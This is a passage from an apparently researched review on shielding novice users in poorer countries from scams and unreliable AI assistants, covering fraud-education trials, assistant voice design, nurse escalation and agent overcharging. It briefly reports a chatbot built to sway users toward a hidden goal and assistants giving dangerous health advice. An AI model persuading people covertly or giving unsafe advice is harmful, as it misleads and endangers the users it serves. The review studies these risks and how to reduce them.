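where s is the share of chats that are scams, d the share of scams the model detects, and f the share of genuine chats it flags by mistake. Suppose that one chat in 100 is a scam, and that the model detects 90% of scams but also flags 2% of genuine chats. Only 31% of its warnings would then be correct. If five chats in 100 were scams, the figure would be 70%. A novice user who gets several false warnings might start ignoring them, or might block a clinic that is writing from a new number.

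Several features of Scam Alert suit experienced users better than novices. People need a smartphone, and they have to know the feature exists and switch it on. The warning appears on the screen. It doesn't cover ordinary text messages or phone calls, which scammers use for fake mobile money notices and "mistaken" transfers. Scam Alert also learns from reported scams. If less educated users report fewer scams, as they did in the Ugandan survey, the model may miss more of the tricks that work on them.

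A scam warning during a phone call could help people who cannot read. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model that runs on the phone, monitors calls and warns the user with a sound and a vibration, for example when a caller asks for payment in gift cards. Google first offered this to English-speaking Pixel owners in the US. For someone with a basic phone, the phone company would have to provide a similar warning through its network, and its software would need access to the call's audio.

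## Teaching users: tips, reminders and practice

People who learn to hang up on a suspicious caller and ring the company's official number can use this habit whether the caller claims to be from a bank, a phone company or a clinic. The habit works on basic phones, which cannot run automatic scam warnings, and people keep it when they switch services. It also works when a lending app's owner is abroad and ignores regulators. Teaching should appeal to both sides of the argument about access because it protects people without delaying their first use of an assistant.

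Knowledge does not always change behaviour. In Malawi, a lesson about digital loans taught people the terms but did not improve repayment. The best trials of whether teaching makes people safer are about fraud, not AI assistants.

### A minute of tips in Kenya

In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 text messages and asked whether each was a scam. Eight were real scams and four were genuine messages from banks and phone companies. The researchers had collected hundreds of examples from Twitter and a Facebook group about fraud, and deliberately chose ones that were hard to classify.

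After classifying six messages, a random half of the participants saw an animated list of tips that Kenyan companies commonly give their customers. The tips included warnings about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords. These participants spent just over a minute on the list, then classified the other six messages.

The tips raised the share of scams that people caught by 8 percentage points, from 69%, but lowered the share of genuine messages that they recognised by 9 points, from 71%. The share of all messages that people classified correctly rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. People who had seen the tips were still more confident in their answers. Paying participants 10 shillings for each correct answer made little difference, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Only 2% of participants classified all 12 messages correctly,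 according to *Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA).

### More suspicion, no more skill

Suppose a woman gets ten messages, five of them scams. Before a lesson, she catches three scams and recognises four genuine messages, so she scores seven out of ten. The lesson makes her more suspicious, so she now catches four scams but recognises only three genuine messages, and still scores seven. She is less likely to lose money to a fraudster but more likely to ignore a reminder from her clinic. Treating genuine messages as scams is called overcaution.

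The score also depends on how many of the messages are scams:

SIA = w × s + (1 − w) × g

Scam identification ability (SIA) is ws + (1 − w)g, where w is the share of messages that are scams, s is the share of scams the person catches, and g is the share of genuine messages the person recognises. In the Kenyan test, the tips raised s by 8 percentage points and lowered g by 9. Two thirds of the messages were scams, so the score rose by about 2 points (⅔ × 8 − ⅓ × 9). For someone who gets one scam in ten messages, the same changes would lower the score by about 7 points (0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 9).

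With the tips, people were readier to call a message a scam but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. The d′ measure from the studies of cloned voices, calculated from the Kenyan averages, was about 1.05 without the tips and 1.04 with them.

That may still be worthwhile, because missing a scam and dismissing a genuine message do different amounts of harm. If one message in ten were a scam, people would wrongly dismiss about ten genuine messages for each extra scam they caught. If every missed scam cost $19, the median loss in the 2025 Kenyan survey, the tips would do more good than harm as long as dismissing a genuine message cost less than about $1.90 on average. The real threshold would be lower, because many people who believe a scam message never send any money. Missing an advertisement does no harm, but missing a warning about a child's vaccination could do a great deal.

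Tips probably work better on everyday messages than these figures suggest. Among the easier messages, Kubilay and colleagues found that tips helped people catch scams without making them reject genuine messages. The harm came from two of the four genuine messages, which had features the tips warned about. The researchers were surprised to find urgent wording, capital letters and shortened links in official texts from banks and Safaricom. Companies could fix this by writing differently, but the success of teaching would then depend on them.

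The tip to treat spelling mistakes as a sign of fraud is also less useful than it was when the researchers collected their examples in 2020 and 2021, because scammers already use ChatGPT to polish their messages.

The tips seemed to improve overall scores only among people with post-secondary education and those who used at least five different digital financial services. The difference is uncertain because these groups are small, but the pattern is discouraging for novice users. Few novices were in the sample, since 73% of participants had post-secondary education and nearly all used the internet on their phones. If tips help only people who already have an advantage, a national campaign could widen the gap between them and novices.

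Nobody yet knows whether people who become overcautious in a survey also avoid useful services afterwards. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026) describes a trial with about 3,500 Kenyans that should help answer this. Some participants get feedback on how well they spot scams, and others learn how common scams are. The researchers then measure how people respond to a genuine text-message offer and to a fraud attempt. The trial runs until February 2027.

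### Longer lessons in Nigeria

A minute of tips may be too little. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, tested longer lessons with 780 people in Zaria, northern Nigeria, most of them small-business owners. A quarter got no lesson, and another quarter read a general warning on a screen. The third group heard seven signs of fraud and wrote them down from memory. The fourth did the same with worked examples, in a 25-minute session. Everyone then judged 20 invented scenarios, half of them fraudulent.

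No lesson changed overall accuracy by more than about one percentage point. After the longest lesson, the share of frauds people caught rose by 3.2 points, while the share of genuine messages they recognised fell by 4.9 points. Both changes could be due to chance, but they match the Kenyan pattern. The two longer lessons also made people 3% to 5% more confident in their judgements. Someone who feels sure is less likely to ask a neighbour for a second opinion, so a lesson that raises confidence without improving accuracy could do harm.

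In a phone quiz four weeks later, people who had taken any of the lessons gave about 15% to 17% more correct answers about the signs of fraud, but knowing the signs did not help them judge a message.

The Nigerian trial was too small to detect an improvement in overall accuracy of less than about 5%, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The participants also had no money at stake. More than half had some higher education and at least 90% in every group had access to a smartphone, so they were not novice users. In *Reducing Non-Institutional Fraud and Building Trust in a Digital Market Platform*, Jang, King and Putman (2023) registered a field experiment to test such lessons with Nigerian businesses outside the laboratory.

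Byrne and colleagues also tried a safeguard that did not require people to judge a message's wording. They gave each participant a five-digit code and later included it in texts to some of them as proof that the message was genuine. About 28% replied to texts with the code and 25% to those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common reason people gave for not replying was that they had been too busy or had forgotten, so the test was weak.

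### A fraud game for basic phones

A Ugandan trial got better results by letting people practise. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports on 27,162 mobile money users, a random half of whom could play an interactive voice response (IVR) game called *Beera Mubangule*, or "Be Ready". The game was free on any phone through an information line that the social enterprise Viamo runs with Airtel Uganda.

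IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* describes a game that follows Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business. They encounter a caller who asks for a PIN, someone who pretends to work for the mobile money company, and a message announcing a prize. Each time, the player has to decide quickly what the couple should do, presses a key, and hears what happens. The game compares dealing with fraud to crossing a road and teaches players to "Stop, Check, Act": end the conversation, consult a person or source they trust, and then take action, such as reporting the number.

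Among the people who could play, 10,656 chose to start, and 93% of them finished both levels, according to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*. That is about 73% of everyone offered the game. They played for an average of 18 minutes. They earned 1,000 shillings ($0.27) per level, so the completion rate might be lower without payment. But more than half played again, which suggests many enjoyed it.

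Interviewers later asked both groups about their experiences. The table shows the percentage of people who gave each answer.

| Answer | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN details | 19.7 | 17.6 |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2 | 24.9 |
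| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2 | 35.6 |
| Made a formal complaint of any kind | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0 | 39.9 |

These changes are modest, except for the increase in reporting. For every 71 people who had the game, about one fewer lost money. More than one in six still shared the details that fraudsters need, although some families share a PIN because they all use the same phone.

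The game seems to have helped women most. Without it, women were more likely than men to lose money. With it, 5.7% of women lost money, the same as the overall share, so the share of men must have been about the same. If women made up half the sample, the men's rate barely differed, at 5.9% without the game and 5.7% with it.

### What the 20% and the 67% refer to

Bird and Mazer write that trained users lost "20% less money to fraud". An article by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, uses that wording in one place and "20% less likely to lose money" in another. IPA's figures support the second version, because the share of people who lost any money fell from 7.1% to 5.7%, a 20% drop. The total amount lost would also have fallen by 20% only if trained victims lost as much on average as untrained victims. If the training mostly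 prevented small thefts, the total fell by less than 20%.

Bird and Mazer report that trained users filed 67% more fraud complaints with Uganda's communications regulator. They also report that the share who filed one rose by 0.36 percentage points from 0.7%, which is an increase of about 51% (0.36 ÷ 0.7). Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the starting share would have to be 0.54% to produce 67%. The two figures may come from different comparison groups or count repeat complaints differently, but Bird and Mazer do not say. The 0.36-point rise means that only about four more people in every thousand complained to the regulator.

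In the survey, by contrast, the share of people who said they had reported a fraud attempt rose by more than 12 percentage points. Much of this difference is to be expected, since people can report fraud to their phone company without going to the regulator. But people who have just taken a course urging them to report fraud may also be more likely to tell an interviewer that they did.

The main result has the same problem, because the losses are also self-reported. Trained people may be ashamed to admit that they were cheated, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also recognise frauds that others would overlook, which would understate it. IPA's summaries do not say how many people answered the follow-up survey. The regulator's records avoid these problems and show that the training changed what some people did, but they do not confirm that people lost less money.

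Bird and Mazer also helped create the programme they evaluated, and now recommend that other countries adopt it. Their partner Viamo runs similar phone lines in other countries and could gain from a wider roll-out. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two groups, but an independent team should repeat the trial before governments rely on the 20% figure.

Still, the effects lasted longer than those of a typical lesson. Byrne and colleagues cite a review of financial education in which 12 hours of teaching had as much effect after ten months as one hour had immediately. According to a conference abstract by Bird and Mazer, *Building critical capabilities against digital deception* (2026), Ugandans who had played a 20-minute game still reported fewer losses nine months later.

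### Did the reminders help?

Some people in the comparison group got text messages urging them to check their SIM registrations and report fraud. Their overall ability to deal with fraud hardly changed (a rise of 0.026 standard deviations, which could be chance), and they may have complained to the regulator slightly less than people who got no messages. Like the Kenyan and Nigerian results, this suggests that telling people what to do achieves little by itself.

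Bird and Mazer go further and conclude that reminders work for people who have already had training, but the trial's design makes this hard to establish. According to IPA, everyone in the game group got seven text messages about six weeks later, while the untrained people got two. No group played the game without getting the texts, so the extra complaints may have come from the game alone, from the texts building on it, or from the larger number of texts. A random half of the game group also got six recorded voice messages, which could show whether repetition helps, but IPA reports no separate result for them.

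### Why practice may have worked better than tips

The Ugandan result is consistent with the other two. Kubilay and Byrne tested whether people could tell a scam from a genuine message by looking at it. Nobody tested this in Uganda, and the players may have been no better at it than anyone else. They could avoid losses without being able to spot a fake if they ended every suspicious call and asked someone they trusted. The same routine would protect them from a cloned voice that no listener could detect.

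For people who read little, this is a more realistic aim than spotting a shortened link. The game was also spoken and offered in Ugandan languages, so its players were probably more like novice users than the participants in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies. However, all the players had mobile money and already used Viamo's phone line. IPA's summaries do not show separate results for people who cannot read.

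The game was much longer than the Kenyan tips, used voice and paid people to finish, so it is unclear which of its features mattered. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 25-minute Nigerian lesson with examples did not improve people's judgement. The loan lesson in Malawi was also a recorded story on the phone. A fair test of practice would compare the game with an equally long recording in which Sarah and Robert make all the decisions.

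The trial also provides some evidence about overcaution. People who had the game used mobile money more for saving, and the share who said the service felt safe rose by 5.3 percentage points. Frightened users would probably have used it less. But nobody checked whether people with the game answered genuine calls from their clinic or bank. Bird and Mazer also count a 2.3-point rise in mobile borrowing as a good sign, but the evidence on digital credit is mixed, so the loans may have been good or bad for the borrowers.

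### What the game would cost

Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game to all 11.4 million Ugandans it could reach would prevent 160,000 to 205,000 frauds a year, worth about $22 each, or $3.5 million to $4.5 million in total. If phone companies carried the calls and texts for free, delivery would cost about $30,000 a year, and each dollar spent would save at least $117. At commercial text-message rates, delivery would cost about $789,000, and each dollar would save $4.40 to $5.70. Development and testing cost less than $150,000, and adapting the game to another country would cost $20,000 to $35,000.

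The lower estimate cannot include payments to players. In the trial, a person who finished both levels earned $0.54. If 72.7% of 11.4 million people finished, as the estimate assumes, paying them all would cost about $4.5 million, as much as the highest estimate of the yearly savings. Without payment the game would be very cheap, but fewer people might finish it. A pilot that offered the game with and without payment could test this for very little money.

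Even the cheap version depends on a phone company carrying the calls free and on somebody acting on the extra complaints. People who report a number and then get another call from it may not bother to report again.

### Teaching people to question an AI assistant

"Stop, check, act" would need changes before it could help with bad advice from an assistant. Scammers usually rush their victims, and players of the Ugandan game learn to treat that pressure as a signal to stop. An assistant can recommend the wrong dose politely and without rushing the user, so the signal would have to be the subject of the question, such as medicine or a large payment. Checking would also be harder, because users can call a mobile money company on its official number, but a farmer may have no vet to call.

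Researchers have begun to test lessons about AI, mostly with people who already use it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the chatbot's specific goal. The warning made people harder to persuade. This is useful against a chatbot with a hidden goal, but people who resist every argument will also reject good ones.

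*The Decision to Verify* (2026) shows the same trade-off when people use a chatbot to look up facts. Those who trusted it more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Scepticism and digital literacy helped people find the correct answer after the chatbot had misled them. The study compared people rather than testing a lesson, but it suggests that teaching users only to trust assistants less would make them overcautious about correct answers.

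Suppose an assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Before a lesson, users follow 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they follow 80% and 40%. Their calibrated trust, the gap between the two rates, has improved from 30 to 40 percentage points. But they now follow nine fewer right answers and only two fewer wrong ones, so they are better off only if following a wrong answer does more than four and a half times as much harm as following a right one does good. That might be true for questions about medicines but not for questions about planting dates.

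Other studies measure what people know or think they know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy about 7% higher than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that American trainees improved on quizzes after each unit of a course but not on general tests of AI literacy. The first group of trainees had only 13 people, so the tests could easily have missed a real gain.

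Training for people who set up assistants may also have gaps. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university educators who took an online course and built their own chatbots. The educators usually tested whether a chatbot handled ordinary questions but seldom improved it afterwards, and their tests did not cover 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. A clinic or farming charity that trains its staff to adapt an assistant could have the same problem.

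None of these trials tested novice users. The closest sample is in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), which tested an AI literacy lesson on 60 people with little chatbot experience. Their average age was 50, and they lived in Australia, Britain, Ireland or the United States. All of them joined through an online research site and typed their conversations with GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have published a trial that taught people with low literacy to question an assistant and then measured how much of its right and wrong advice they followed.

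The Ugandan game could be a cheap starting point for a practice exercise on AI advice. Instead of dealing with a fraudster, its characters Sarah and Robert could ask a voice assistant about a sick goat or a loan, and players would decide whether to follow the advice or ask someone first. Some of the advice would have to be good, and players would have to lose points for rejecting it.

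## Changing how the assistant speaks and when a human steps in

Even a good lesson protects only the people who take it, and more than a quarter of the Ugandans offered the fraud game did not finish it. A change to the assistant reaches everyone who uses it, including someone who borrows a neighbour's phone to ask one question. The operator might change only the wording of replies, or have a nurse answer the hardest questions.

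Much of the evidence on changing how the assistant speaks and when a human steps in comes from ASHAs, India's community health workers. They resemble novice users more than the online volunteers in most AI research do, but they have health training.

### The same advice in four voices

In August 2024, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of four WhatsApp health assistants. None of the women had used this kind of chatbot before. All four versions gave the same information in Hindi but presented it differently. When asked about the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the neutral version said that babies should get it at birth, or within a year if they missed it. The statistics version added that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave it at birth. The friend version credited the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA. The official version cited Health Department guidelines and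 showed the department's emblem.

Each woman first compared the versions in pairs. The friend version won 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the official version won 11. The women then read one short exchange from each version and said whether they would follow the advice, which was wrong about half the time.

Two of the four questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had clear answers in the ASHAs' training. The other two were ambiguous because the training's answer was hard to carry out in a village. In one of these, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

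For the official version on clear questions, calibrated trust (correct advice followed minus wrong advice followed) was

90.5% − 9.1% = 81.4 percentage points

The table gives the results for all four versions, in percentages and percentage points.

| Version | Clear: correct advice followed | Clear: wrong advice followed | Clear: calibrated trust | Ambiguous: correct advice followed | Ambiguous: wrong advice followed | Ambiguous: calibrated trust |
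|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8 | 55.6 | 26.3 | 85.7 | 53.3 | 32.4 |
| Statistics | 86.7 | 57.1 | 29.5 | 71.4 | 80.0 | −8.6 |
| Friend | 75.0 | 90.0 | −15.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | −6.2 |
| Official | 90.5 | 9.1 | 81.4 | 88.9 | 7.1 | 81.8 |

The percentages for clear questions work out to 18 of 20 wrong answers followed for the friend version and 1 of 11 for the official version. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 68% to 99% for the friend version and from under 1% to about 41% for the official version. These ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Across both kinds of question, the women followed 34 of the friend version's 36 wrong answers and 2 of the official version's 25.

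The size of the gap is less certain. There were only five questions of each kind, and the researchers assigned them at random, so the official version may have had the more obvious mistakes. It scored significantly higher than the neutral version on calibrated trust (p = 0.04), but the friend version did not score significantly lower (p = 0.095). The neutral result is also worrying, because the women followed more than half of that version's wrong advice and many assistants sound neutral.

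### Why the favourite version was the least safe

ASHAs often take their questions to another ASHA first. Their supervisor may be several kilometres away, and may be unkind. One woman told the researchers that her supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. An assistant that sounded like a colleague fitted the ASHAs' habit of asking each other.

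On clear questions, the friend version felt like confirmation from a colleague. "I didn't stop to think," one woman said. On ambiguous questions, the women took the colleague's example as evidence. One woman read that a child who missed the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she assumed it was a new rule because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice.

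It makes sense to trust real colleagues, because they know what local families will accept and have to face the people they advise. Radhika was invented, so no colleague was answerable for her advice.

The official version made some women compare the advice with what they had learned. One said she "slowed down and compared", which was how she saw the mistake, but she also said she already knew the right answer. A farmer asking about an unfamiliar drug has no training to compare the answer with, so an official tone might not help him.

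The official voice may also discourage people from asking questions. Some women found it strict and long-winded, and one said she would feel judged if she asked it about menstruation or family planning. The mock-ups did not let the women ask their own questions, so the experiment could not measure how many would have avoided asking. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using a friendly voice while people explore a subject and an official one, with a citation, when they ask about doses or referrals. They also propose combining a colleague's story with the guideline, but they have not tested either idea.

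### Could an official voice make a false assistant more convincing?

Anyone can copy an emblem. Scammers already imitate M-Pesa, and a seller of fake medicines could run an assistant that cites government guidelines. In the experiment, the official version's wrong answers also cited government guidelines falsely. The ASHAs rejected nearly all of them, but unlike most novice users, they had studied the real guidelines.

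ASHABot, a working assistant for ASHAs, gives more reason for concern. Its welcome messages named Rajasthan's health ministry as a partner. According to *ASHABot*, this strengthened the women's trust, because they believed that "whatever the government says is correct". They also said they would be more inclined to believe the assistant than their supervising nurse if the two disagreed. On WhatsApp the assistant was called "Saheli" (female friend), so it combined a friendly persona with government backing.

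The two results can both be true. The ASHAs in the experiment saw one official message and could check it against their training, while ASHABot's users had received mostly correct answers for months. But an official voice is a doubtful safeguard for people who cannot check the advice or who sent it.

### Sending hard questions to nurses

The non-profit Khushi Baby ran ASHABot for 107 days in 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Khushi Baby also helped with the experiment on voices, and Vashistha and Jain worked on both studies, so the studies are not independent.

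ASHABot used GPT-4 to answer questions, drawing on documents that doctors had vetted. When it could not find an answer in them, it replied "I don't know" and sent the question to several nurses. If at least three agreed, it sent the ASHA their joint answer.

The nurses received 264 questions this way, about one in six of the clinical questions. The system sent them 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491. Only 19 questions got a joint answer, after 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

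The nurses had reasons not to answer. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some feared leaving a record of what they did not know. They also had no way to ask for missing details, which made some questions impossible to answer safely, such as one about a dose that could have been for either the mother or the newborn. The rule requiring three nurses to agree added to the delay. Individual nurses took about 31 hours on average to reply, so accepting one nurse's reply would have produced more answers sooner, but with less checking.

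A late answer may not arrive at all, because WhatsApp lets an organisation send ordinary messages only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, the organisation must use a template that WhatsApp has approved. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) found that this limit explained most of the failed messages from a maternal health assistant in Nigeria, and that approved templates would recover most of the loss.

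Human backup is also hard to expand. In the pilot, each ASHA generated a question for the nurses about once every eight days. At that rate, a million users would generate about 123,000 a day. Supporters of early access can fairly object that requiring a person behind every unanswered question would keep most assistants small. Paid nurses could instead handle only urgent questions, but the assistant would then have to recognise them.

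The ASHAs came to trust ASHABot by asking it questions they already knew the answers to. As it kept getting these right, they checked its answers less often. The interviews cannot show whether this trust was well calibrated, because the researchers did not test how the women responded to wrong answers and interviewed only those who had asked at least ten questions. In one reported disagreement, ASHABot correctly advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. The ASHA believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse wrongly agreed, which shows that a human check can also introduce mistakes.

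Interest in the assistant did not last everywhere. Sehgal and colleagues later found that 19 of 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan knew about it, but none had used it in the previous month. One blamed her workload, and another said she could not afford the data for WhatsApp.

### Telling people to see someone

A cheaper option is for the assistant to tell the user to see a health worker or call a helpline. Failing to do so was one of the two most common faults in the dangerous ChatGPT conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined.

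Training can make models better at responding to people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards help from others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of a standard the company set itself. The figure does not measure how many people reached help.

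A referral can cost a poor family a day's wages and a bus fare, and it may not lead to care. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes three health assistants on WhatsApp. Many of their users cannot afford private care or have no lung rehabilitation nearby. The researchers use simulated patients to test whether the assistants recognise when someone needs a clinician. Operators can test emergencies this way without endangering anyone, but they cannot learn whether a real patient would make the journey.

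GiveDirectly's call-centre alerts go further, because staff can phone the user. This suits people who would struggle to find help themselves, but it reduces their privacy. Some ASHAs withheld questions from ASHABot because they suspected Khushi Baby was monitoring them. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared the record might leak and harm the woman's family.

### Answering only from vetted documents

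Before ASHABot's launch, field workers and other testers asked it 374 questions. It answered 290 accurately, though 17 of those answers were incomplete. It answered 9 inaccurately and replied "I don't know" to the other 75, so 3% of the answers it gave were wrong. Two doctors who later reviewed samples were stricter, putting accuracy at about 94% and 85%. Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved material, including inconsistent doses.

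These figures are encouraging, but *ASHABot* does not compare them with GPT-4's answers to the same questions without the documents. The low error rate may be due as much to the model, or to its tendency to decline questions, as to the vetting of the documents.

The main drawback was that one question in five got no answer. If ASHABot had guessed at those 75 questions and got 50 right and 25 wrong, declining would have withheld two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. Declining would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as a right one did good.

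Many of the refusals happened because the software misheard or mistranslated words, not because the documents had gaps. For example, it turned "ASHA" into "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. Voice messages made up 27% of the ASHAs' messages but 38% of the questions sent to the nurses. Restricting an assistant to vetted answers may therefore frustrate voice users more than people who type, unless speech recognition improves too.

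### Showing doubt

The "I don't know" replies made many ASHAs trust ASHABot more, because they took its other answers to be reliable. When an ASHA spoke her question, the reply also included the software's transcript of it. These transcripts lowered some women's confidence. One who usually spoke her questions decided to ask her nurse about vaccines instead, in case the software transcribed her question wrongly. Her caution was sensible, but it depended on being able to read the transcript and having a nurse to ask.

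An assistant can also give an answer and warn that it may be wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts such as "are you sure?" reduced overreliance, and others in which displaying a model's confidence helped but was not enough by itself. They recommend that health assistants admit low confidence in plain words and explain where an answer comes from, but they did not test these recommendations with the ASHAs.

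A warning helps only if the answers it appears on are more likely to be wrong than the others. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and it attaches a warning to 20 answers, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who ignores every answer with a warning avoids seven mistakes but loses 13 correct answers. A user who can check those 20 with a nurse loses only time. The warning is therefore much less useful to someone with nobody to ask.

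### Asking before paying

Assistants that can act for people need a way to stop before making a mistaken payment. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a person's apps. A separate check runs before the agents act, and users can set rules about what the agents may do. Having such a check does not show how many bad payments it would stop, or whether a first-time user would understand a request to confirm a payment.

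Experience with mobile money suggests that confirmation has limits. Most Kenyan users have sent money to a wrong number at some point, despite having to enter a PIN. A person who has approved 99 correct payments may approve the hundredth without looking. Confirmation is also weak against fraud, because a victim who believes they are returning a mistaken transfer wants to send the money.

A pause might work better for large or unusual payments. Slower loans in Mexico had a lower default rate, but this is only indirect evidence because the delay was in receiving money, not sending it. A pause could also do harm when someone needs to pay a hospital. For a person who reads little, the assistant should at least say the recipient's name and the amount aloud before asking for the PIN.

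### Using what the user has already disclosed

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in the dangerous conversations they examined, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant fact, such as an ulcer or an operation. They propose safety checks that use this information but have not tested any.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with invented people. American professionals wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and money questions. An AI judge scored the answers on a seven-point safety scale. The scores averaged about 5 for a generic user, but only 3 when the judge knew the user was highly vulnerable.

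The researchers then added up to five facts about the person to each question. With these facts, the models gave safer advice to highly vulnerable users, raising the score for that group from 3 to almost 4, but a gap remained. The researchers had also asked regular AI users in the US which facts they would mention. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of their top five facts matched the professionals'. A novice user may be less likely to know which facts matter.

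Newer systems benefit from context too. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models on questions that included images and reports that all eight gave safer answers when they had the user's background. Without it, they tended to give stock advice such as "consult a professional", and none reliably worked out a hidden vulnerability from the picture and conversation.

ChatGPT now carries some of this information forward in short "safety summaries" of what a user disclosed earlier. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. The tests covered crises rather than everyday questions about medicines or diet.

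Knowing more about a user does not guarantee a safer answer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested 16 older models that were given a profile of each user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, at only 32.2 out of 100, and scored 68.5 for helpfulness. GPT-4o mini scored 94.6 for helpfulness but 4.1 for safety. Personal details can also make a harmful request look legitimate to a model, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) explains.

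The largest drawback is the loss of privacy. The assistant has to keep a record of a user's surgery to recognise that an exercise is dangerous for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest storing such profiles on the phone, letting them expire, or giving users control over them. Storing them on the phone keeps them from the company, but a husband or brother who uses the same handset could still see them. None of these tests involved novice users. On a shared phone, it may be safer for the assistant to ask each time who the medicine is for and whether that person is pregnant or has been ill, though each question makes a voice call longer.

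## Rules and checks on providers

If an assistant tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine, that person sees only one answer and may never learn it was wrong. The provider can keep records of every conversation, search them for the same mistake, count the people who received it and correct it for everyone. This is the main argument for making providers, rather than users, responsible for preventing harm. Similarly, with digital credit in Malawi, only the phone company's loan records revealed the true late fee.

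A provider that can find its mistakes may still have no reason to look for them. Regulators can give it one through fines and licences, and customers can do so by complaining or switching providers. The best evidence that such pressure works comes from a trial with mobile money agents.

### Dishonest agents in Ghana

Mobile money agents in Ghana must charge the phone company's official fees, but some charge more and keep the difference. Annan (2023, *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*) tested two ways to stop this in 130 rural localities. In 31 of them, researchers told customers the official fees for common transactions. In 32, they gave customers a free phone number for reporting overcharging. They did both in 35 localities and neither in the other 32. The researchers also told the agents what the customers had learned. The team visited three times in two months, explained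 everything aloud and left printed copies.

Local residents posed as customers and made real transactions to measure overcharging. Before the programme, agents overcharged on 22% of these transactions, adding 82% to the official fee on average. Customers had little chance of noticing, because when researchers asked about the official fees, the typical customer was right 42% of the time, compared with 80% for the typical agent.

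More than seven months after the visits, agents in the comparison localities were overcharging on 29% of transactions. The programmes cut this by 21 percentage points, or 72%. The published version, Annan (2025), gives the same figures. The total cost of a transaction, including overcharges, fell from about 1.7% of its value to 1.1%.

Customers also moved about 46% more money each week, and the share who saved through mobile money rose by 7.5 percentage points. The programme had no effect on poverty. These results rely on what people told interviewers by phone, so they are less certain than the fall in overcharging. Honest agents did not earn less, because they had more business. Annan estimates that an agent made about 13.60 cedis ($2.70) on sales of 800 cedis without the programme and 13.75 cedis on sales of 1,250 cedis with it.

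A simple formula shows why the fee information and the phone number might work better together. Overcharging pays if

g > n × r × F

where g is the extra charge, n the chance that the customer notices it, r the chance that a customer who notices reports it, and F what a report costs the agent. Suppose n and r are both 10%, so that customers report one overcharge in 100. Raising either to 50% would increase that to five in 100, and raising both would increase it to 25. In the trial, the combined programme increased saving more than either part alone. For overcharging, the differences between the programmes were too small to be sure of. Annan thinks agents mainly feared a bad reputation, which would work in much the same way.

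The results are encouraging for novice users. Overcharging fell most where many customers had been uninformed and agents faced more competition. It also fell among agents in the same localities whom the researchers had not approached, so customers who had learned nothing could benefit too. The working paper puts this second fall at 21 points, and J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* puts it at 15.

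The phone company could have run this programme itself and would have gained from the extra business. But most of the 29 managers Annan asked to predict the results expected no effect. Companies may therefore need a legal duty to adopt safeguards, even ones that would make them money.

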